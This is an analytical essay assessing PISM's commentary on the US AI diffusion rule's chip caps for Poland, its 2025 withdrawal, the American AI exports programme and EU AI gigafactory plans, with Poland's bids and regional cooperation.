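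According to PISM, Poland had around 5,000 advanced chips, mostly in universities and research centres, equal to 10% of the cap. Poland would still have started with its full allowance, because BIS did not count chips exported before 2025. To reach the cap, Polish buyers would have had to import ten times as many chips as the country already had within three years, not counting small purchases. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion.

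The H100 dates from 2022, and buyers have since moved on to faster chips. CSIS calculates that the same cap would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 GB300s. It describes this as the cap shrinking, which is a little misleading because the permitted computing power stays the same. The cap would have become tighter only relative to the growing clusters of the leading AI companies.

### Who had to keep 75% of its chips in Tier I

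PISM wrongly states that "no company from Tier I countries" could place more than 25% of its computing capacity in Tier II, or more than 7% in any one Tier II country. Those limits applied only to companies with a Universal Validated End User authorisation, which let a Tier I company build data centres across most of the world without applying for each shipment. American holders also had to keep at least half of their capacity in the United States. A Tier I company without the authorisation could still use the small-buyer allowance, apply for ordinary licences, or seek certification for a single country.

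The mistake matters less in practice than in law, since the permit was mainly useful to the big cloud companies, which were the most likely to build large data centres in Poland. The limits were also quite loose for a country of Poland's size. A company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have put 7% of them, or 70,000, in Poland. That is more than the whole national cap, and BIS counted only licensed exports towards that cap. CSIS cites industry data showing that Tier I countries already had more than 75% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. It expected Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, to hit the 7% limit. PISM's forecast that the rule would make it harder for Tier I companies to build in Tier II is therefore plausible for Malaysia but weak for Poland.

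### Minor effects now, a barrier later

PISM's first conclusion is that the short-term effects would be minor, because companies had 120 days to comply and 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model. Both reasons hold up. According to CSIS, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. At 4,992 TPP each, these come to about 125 million TPP, or 16% of Poland's cap.

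The Spotlight omits one immediate problem. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digitalisation, complained that public procurement was hard to plan because the rule ran until 2027 but a new administration might rearrange everything. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) translates his remarks along with other Polish reactions.

PISM's second conclusion was that private companies in Tier II would need more than 50,000 chips in the long term to create leading models. PISM doesn't say how many a leading model needs, but one can infer BIS's estimate from the rule. BIS set the limits for certified companies about 12 months behind the cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced model. Shifting those limits a year earlier gives an estimate of around 120,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 in 2026. Poland's cap was less than half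 of the first number and less than a sixth of the second.

The forecast for 2026 looks about right. In October 2025 Amazon announced that it had built a cluster of nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic uses to train its models. Measured by TPP, the cluster is equivalent to about 330,000 H100s.

DeepSeek released R1 three days after the Spotlight came out. The roughly 2,000 H800s used to train that model would have taken up only about 4% of Poland's cap. A lab also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, but the cap was clearly no obstacle to building a model slightly behind the best, so PISM's verdict is right only if "leading" means the very frontier.

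It is also hard to reconcile with PISM's own figure of 320,000 chips for a certified company. With that many chips, a certified Polish company could in theory have built a cluster only a year behind the largest in the world. But another condition, which PISM doesn't mention, barred certified companies from training a closed model with 10²⁶ or more calculations anywhere outside Tier I without BIS's permission. The rule's explanation says that Tier II countries could develop "any AI models short of the frontier". PISM was therefore right that the rule would keep Poland from the frontier, but for a company able to get certified, the training restriction was a bigger barrier than the number of chips.

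That restriction had a large gap. BIS exempted models with published weights, as well as closed models no more capable than the best published one. CSIS warned that this would push Tier II countries towards open models, where China was strongest.

At early 2025 levels of demand, Polish buyers would almost certainly not have reached the cap. The most likely way to exceed it was an EU project. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 of the latest chips each. If those were B200s, one gigafactory in Poland would have needed more than four times the national cap, so its owner would have had to obtain certification. The same project in Spain or Germany would not have faced a cap.

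PISM's warning about Poland's digital strategy for 2035 is less convincing. The caps ran only to 2027, and BIS intended to review them every year after that. The strategy also depends at least as much on using AI as on building it. PISM says Tier II countries might be forced to import the most advanced models, but Poland was already doing so.

### Objections and Polish anger

PISM called the choice of Tier I countries unclear and "questionable". BIS gave two criteria. A government had to have measures to prevent advanced technology from being diverted, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common interests of the US and its allies. PISM paraphrased the second as agreement with US security and foreign policy, which makes it sound more definite than it was. BIS published no scores and did not explain why any particular country had failed.

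CSIS suspects that Washington unofficially screened countries, wanting partners whose enforcement mirrored its own and seeing some Eastern European countries as diversion risks. This would explain why Poland's military loyalty did not help it. Small Wars Journal cites the sale of F-35 fighters as proof that Washington trusted Poland with sensitive technology, but guarding jets on an air base is different from checking what private companies resell. EU members share one regulation on dual-use exports but enforce it nationally, so the quality of enforcement could vary. Without published evidence, neither Poland nor anyone else could tell what it needed to fix.

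The objection about the single market is the strongest. Goods are supposed to move freely within the EU, but a German company would have needed American permission to resell its chips to a Polish one. BIS also looked at where the buyer's ultimate parent was based, so a Polish company building a data centre in Berlin would not have qualified for Germany's exemption from the cap.

PISM also asked whether buyers could get around the national cap by setting up fictitious companies to place small orders. BIS had partly addressed this by counting purchases by ultimate parent, so a group's subsidiaries shared one allowance of 1,700 chips a year. It also barred sales through distributors, required each buyer to certify its total, and required exporters to notify it of any shipment equivalent to about 200 H100s or more. Front companies with nominally separate owners could still have evaded the cap,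 since the system relied on what buyers declared.

Polish politicians reacted far more strongly than PISM did. President Andrzej Duda said that Poland was in the "second basket" of countries and that this would harm it. Krzysztof Gawkowski, a deputy prime minister, called the decision incomprehensible and asked the foreign minister to act urgently. The digital ministry complained that nobody had consulted it. Krzysztof Paszyk, the development minister, said that European allies could easily become collateral damage in the American campaign against China. Jarosław Królewski, the founder of the AI company Synerise, suggested it might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II".

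Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, came closest to interpreting the rule correctly. He took it to mean that countries like Poland should forget about developing superintelligence and make do with ordinary applications. In Visegrad Insight's *AI Chip Limits* (2025), the journalist Sylwia Czubkowska saw a threat of technological stagnation for the whole region, but this is hard to reconcile with a cap ten times Poland's existing stock of chips.

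According to Wójtowicz and Zaręba, European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen and trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič also expressed concern, arguing that selling chips to the entire EU was in America's own interest.

PISM advised Poland and the EU to negotiate changes to the rule with the incoming Trump administration while BIS was still taking comments. They could do this through the Trade and Technology Council (an EU-US forum) and Poland's presidency of the EU Council, which ran until June. PISM also suggested working with American critics of the rule, such as Nvidia, and urged the EU's Tier II members to push jointly for Tier I status.

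BIS had explained how a government could double its cap but not how it could join Tier I. Promotion would therefore have been a political decision, and 17 countries acting together had a better chance of obtaining it than one acting alone. PISM does not discuss the risk that one government might settle for doubling its own cap and leave the others behind.

### The withdrawal

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The department promised to publish a formal notice of rescission and, later, a replacement. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements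 and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

Washington stopped enforcing the caps but apparently did not remove them from the regulations. A copy of the US regulations that CustomsMobile last checked on 26 August 2026 still included instructions for exporters applying to ship chips to a country with a TPP cap. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set out the new policy on selling H200s to China by amending a paragraph that came from the diffusion rule.

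There is no public evidence that European lobbying caused the withdrawal. The diplomatic reason the department gave resembles PISM's warning that the rule would weaken the credibility of American digital diplomacy in the EU. But India, Israel and the Gulf states were also in Tier II, and Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, at the start of a tour that produced large chip deals with the Saudis and the United Arab Emirates. American companies had also campaigned against the rule. Nvidia condemned it publicly, and an Oracle executive attacked it in a series of blog posts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's docket held only 67 comments when the formal consultation closed. European complaints may have added to the pressure, but Nvidia and the Gulf governments had more to offer the new administration.

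## PISM's advice to Poland and the EU after the tier rule

In January 2025 Wójtowicz and Zaręba advised Poland to seek changes to the tier rule through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which the EU and the US set up in 2021. Seven weeks later Wójtowicz concluded that the TTC would probably end quietly. Over the next year she wrote three more papers on American AI policy and Europe's response, and her advice shifted from securing American chips to reducing the need for them.

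### The Trade and Technology Council

Wójtowicz (2025), in *Przyszłość Rady ds. Handlu i Technologii za prezydentury Donalda Trumpa*, a Bulletin of 6 March on the TTC's future under Trump, set out four scenarios:

| Scenario | What the TTC would discuss | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| It stops meeting | Nothing | High |
| It continues with a narrower agenda or at a lower rank | Uncontroversial subjects such as supply-chain security | Moderate |
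| It keeps its rank and adapts to US priorities | Supply chains, with some work on new technologies and China | Moderate |
| It gains importance | China and supply chains, with some work on technology and climate | Low |

The TTC achieved little in its first years. Wójtowicz lists a 6G roadmap, shared AI terminology and an early-warning system for chip shortages. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank close to Trump, questioned whether the TTC should exist, and some Democrats also thought it ineffective. Wójtowicz expected Washington to ignore the TTC rather than abolish it. That was already happening, since the last meeting had been in April 2024 and the two sides had missed the next one.

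She was right. The TTC has apparently not met since, and the EU and the US have instead bargained over technology in their tariff talks. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its technology security requirements with American ones.

Wójtowicz wanted the European Commission to save the TTC by proposing projects that Washington would like, such as joint tariffs on Chinese technology. She wanted Poland to lobby for this together with the Commission's Henna Virkkunen, mainly because of its interest in semiconductors. The advice was easy to follow, but by her own forecast it was unlikely to work.

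### Would Trump keep AI at home?

In her Bulletin of 7 April 2025, Wójtowicz expected Trump to limit other countries' ability to develop AI so that most investment would go to the US. She wrote that he based this policy on the belief that the US should stay at least a year ahead. She also pointed to his planned tariffs on imported chips and to Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project, which she thought would come with tight restrictions on foreign access. She predicted that the policy would backfire by pushing partners to build their own AI, as France was doing with the company Mistral.

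The first half of the forecast proved wrong, at least for chips. Five weeks later the administration dropped the tier rule, and it has since allowed Nvidia to sell powerful chips even to China. In November 2026 it agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

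The second half has held up better. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Poland and six other states launched EFAI, a project meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese technology. But European governments are reacting more to the risks of relying on a seller who might change his mind than to a refusal to sell. Wójtowicz also wrote that other countries' models already did at least as well in tests as the best American ones. That was generous in 2025, and in late 2026 the strongest public models are all American.

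### What is in an AI export package

By July 2025 the administration was promoting AI exports, so Wójtowicz's objection changed. Her PISM Spotlight of 28 July, *U.S. Presents "AI Action Plan"* (2025), describes an offer to sell a single bundle of chips, servers, cloud services, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for sectors such as health and farming. She wrote that countries would have to negotiate individually with Washington and accept the whole bundle, terms she called "stricter" than the tier rule.

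The legal basis is an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July, the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). It sets out what American sellers must offer to get government help, and places no duties on buyers. The details came in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A sale would go roughly like this:

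1. Companies form a consortium under an American lead member and propose a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications.
2. The Commerce Department consults other departments and decides whether the package serves the national interest.
3. US officials put the approved package on a "menu" that they show to foreign governments and companies.
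4. A buyer agrees terms with the consortium. The US government may help with loans, guarantees, political risk insurance or a faster review of export licences, but it promises none of these.

The department received 78 applications by the summer, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November it chose 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the programme "American SI Exports", where SI stands for "super intelligence", as Stan reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply with an offer for a specific foreign customer, according to a Chinese newswire item on Sina, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

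"Stricter" is therefore the wrong word for the programme, which, unlike the tier rule, has no caps. Each consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but the call for proposals allows individual deals that use only some of them. Buyers can also go outside the programme. The chip licences that Washington introduced in November 2026 are separate from it, and Poland is not among the countries they target, judging by CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Wójtowicz's description of governments negotiating one by one fits Qatar much better than Poland.

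Her argument about dependence is stronger. The programme favours packages in which at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from American manufacturing, and in most cases Americans must own at least 51% of the company behind the model. A hospital that takes its cloud, models and applications from one consortium will find it harder to switch suppliers than one that bought only chips. But in "exceptional cases" a foreign company can supply the hardware or the model for a package sold in its own country, so a Polish model could in principle be part of a package for Poland.

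Wójtowicz also feared that Washington would demand looser regulation in return, weakening the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. The order partly supports her. It instructs the secretary of state to help partners create "pro-innovation" regulatory environments and to analyse foreign rules that put American products at a disadvantage, but it does not make looser regulation a condition of sale. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but European companies had lobbied for that too, and Washington had not yet approved any packages.

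The American critics Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn instead, in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If so, it will neither help nor harm Poland much.

### The case for specialised models

Wójtowicz (2026) argues in a February Policy Paper, *N(AI)jaśniejsza przyszłość dla UE?* (a pun on "the brightest future for the EU"), that the EU is choosing dependence by copying the American strategy. The Commission's InvestAI plan aims to raise €200 billion over five years, including €50 billion from public funds. At the time, €20 billion was to pay for four of the planned AI gigafactories.

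She argues that Europe is buying computing power without deciding what it is for. Her best evidence is the think tank Interface's study of 13 of the EU's existing, smaller AI factories. Nine of them each covered at least five sectors, and only one, HammerHAI near Stuttgart, concentrated on its region's own industry.

She writes that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are currently aiming for the 100,000 chips planned for each gigafactory, but those companies had already passed that number. A gigafactory filled with Nvidia B200s would have the computing power of about 227,000 H100s, roughly two thirds of the cluster that Amazon had built for Anthropic by October 2025. The correction strengthens her argument, since it means Europe is even less likely to win on scale.

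She then gives three reasons why the American approach suits Europe badly:

- **Chips.** The most advanced ones come from Taiwan, where a conflict with China could cut off supply. The EU's €43 billion Chips Act will take years to have an effect.
- **Energy.** European industry has paid on average 50% more for electricity than American industry over the past decade. If new data centres outpace clean power, Europe may have to import more American gas.
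- **Capital.** From 2013 to 2023 American AI companies attracted about $486 billion in private investment, against $76 billion in the EU. Poland, Greece, Cyprus and Slovenia depend heavily on EU funds for what they invest in AI.

The capital gap is the most serious of these. The chip argument is true but also applies to specialised models, although they need fewer chips. She overstates the energy problem when she writes that one gigafactory could use as much electricity as several million households. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 current Nvidia chips draw very roughly 200 megawatts, or about 1.75 terawatt-hours a year. That is as much as about 500,000 European homes use, at 3.5 megawatt-hours each.

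Her main recommendation is to spend at least 30% of InvestAI, about €60 billion, on AI for particular sectors such as health care, energy, defence and public administration. The EU can't allocate that much on its own, because it is more than InvestAI's entire public share. Private investors would have to agree, and she notes that they overwhelmingly put their money into infrastructure for general models.

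She also wants stricter checks on training data, which is sensible, and investment in quantum computers to leapfrog today's data centres. The quantum plan is unlikely to succeed, since nobody has shown that a quantum computer can train or run large AI models more cheaply.

### Does more computing still help?

The paper also assumes that making current models bigger is unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Wójtowicz cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. She adds that existing models cannot reason independently and that more data will not fix their errors.

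Later results have weakened the claim about reasoning. In early 2025 Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8% on their full set of expert-level questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a score of 74.2% for a model using tools. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, after about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

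This doesn't prove the 76% wrong. They were asked about AGI, and much of the progress since has come from training models to reason through problems, not just from feeding them more text. But these methods also need a lot of computing, as do 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. Google DeepMind partly credited more computing power for the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). To justify buying fewer chips, Wójtowicz would need to show that extra computing no longer improves AI much, but the evidence suggests it still does.

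Her argument is stronger on errors. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test in which 14% of seven chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. Checked data for a narrow purpose could well help with such errors.

The case for large European data centres doesn't depend on AGI either. Quartz (2026) reports that Virkkunen calls access to computing on this scale a "strategic necessity". According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, the new sites would more than double the EU's AI computing power, and each would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running there. The industry that would use the sites also supports them. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies,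 calls gigafactories critical infrastructure.

Specialised models also tend to start from general ones. The developers of Wójtowicz's two Polish examples, Bielik and PLLuM, took open models from companies such as Mistral and Meta and trained them further on Polish text. If those companies stopped publishing their models, Europe would need the capacity to train its own. The same chips can be used for both general and specialised models, so the EU could build gigafactories and still follow much of her advice on how to use them. It would still depend on American suppliers, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure chips for the bidders. But owning the chips is safer than renting them from an American cloud company, which can cut off a customer overnight.

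### What Poland should build

Wójtowicz recommends that Poland start a joint AI strategy for Central and Eastern Europe, invest in Polish-language models for public services, and ensure its gigafactory has a clear specialisation, preferably cybersecurity.

The language models are the most practical of these. Six research institutions built PLLuM, which the digital ministry released in February 2025 and plans to use as an assistant in mObywatel, the government's app for citizens. Wójtowicz adds that, according to research, Polish is one of the most precise languages for giving AI instructions. She probably means *One ruler to measure them all* (2025), in which Kim and colleagues tested how well models find information in long texts in 26 languages. Polish came first, but that is weak evidence that it is more precise for instructions, and it gives Polish companies no obvious advantage.

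She also writes that a gigafactory "will be built" in Poland. That was premature, since whether Poland will get one is still undecided. *AI Gigafactories Consultations*, from the EU's supercomputing body, the EuroHPC JU, counts 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states in 2025. The formal competition opened on 30 July 2026 and allows at most seven winners. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) divides these into three sites with at least 100,000 chips and four with at least 75,000.

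The EU and its member states are supposed to provide €10 billion, mostly by buying computing time in advance, and private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion. But the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, and most of the rest depends on its next long-term budget, which governments have not yet agreed on.

The organisers have split the competition into two lots. Bidding for one closed on 3 December 2026. They extended the deadline for the other to 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to approve their share of the money, according to the EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the EuroHPC JU promised that selection would take place in early 2027 and operations would start within 18 months, so the first sites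 could open in the second half of 2028.

In July a government committee backed Poland's bid for an AI gigafactory with €100 million (Interia Biznes, *Polska zawalczy o gigafabrykę AI*). Deputy minister Standerski said in September that he had heard of three Polish consortia preparing bids (netTG.pl, *Polska i Czechy mają porozumienie ws. gigafabryki AI*). One of them is led by the property developer DL Invest Group, which wants to build in Silesia with the Silesian University of Technology as its scientific partner (netTG.pl, *Gigafabryka AI na Śląsku*). The Polish government can't pick the winner, because member states have no role in the evaluation.

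Poland has done part of what Wójtowicz wanted on regional cooperation. It signed a memorandum with Czechia in September, and Standerski would prefer a gigafactory with one part in each country. Hungary, Slovakia, Croatia and Lithuania would share the capacity of a Polish site. Lithuania will pay only if the Polish-led consortium wins, according to Lrytas' *Lietuva ir Lenkija kartu kuria Europos dirbtinio intelekto gigagamyklą* (2026). These are agreements to share computing power, which is less than the common strategy for specialised AI that she proposed. The EU's tender covers general services, from training the most advanced models to running finished ones, and doesn't require specialisation either.

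In 2021 PISM hoped that Poland could attract a chip plant, and two years later Intel announced a $4.6 billion factory at Miękinia, near Wrocław. The factory would have cut, tested and packaged chips made elsewhere, so Poland would still have depended on foreign foundries. Intel paused the project in September 2024 and dropped it in July 2025.

Taiwanese manufacturers have also chosen Miękinia, confirming it in June 2026 as the site of a 150-hectare technology park alongside a semiconductor project by the electronics maker Foxconn, according to China Observers' *Beijing's First Polish Restrictions*. Whether this makes Poland less reliant on Taiwan will depend on what Foxconn does there. A packaging or assembly plant would bring jobs and skills, but Poland would still have to import the advanced chips for a gigafactory.
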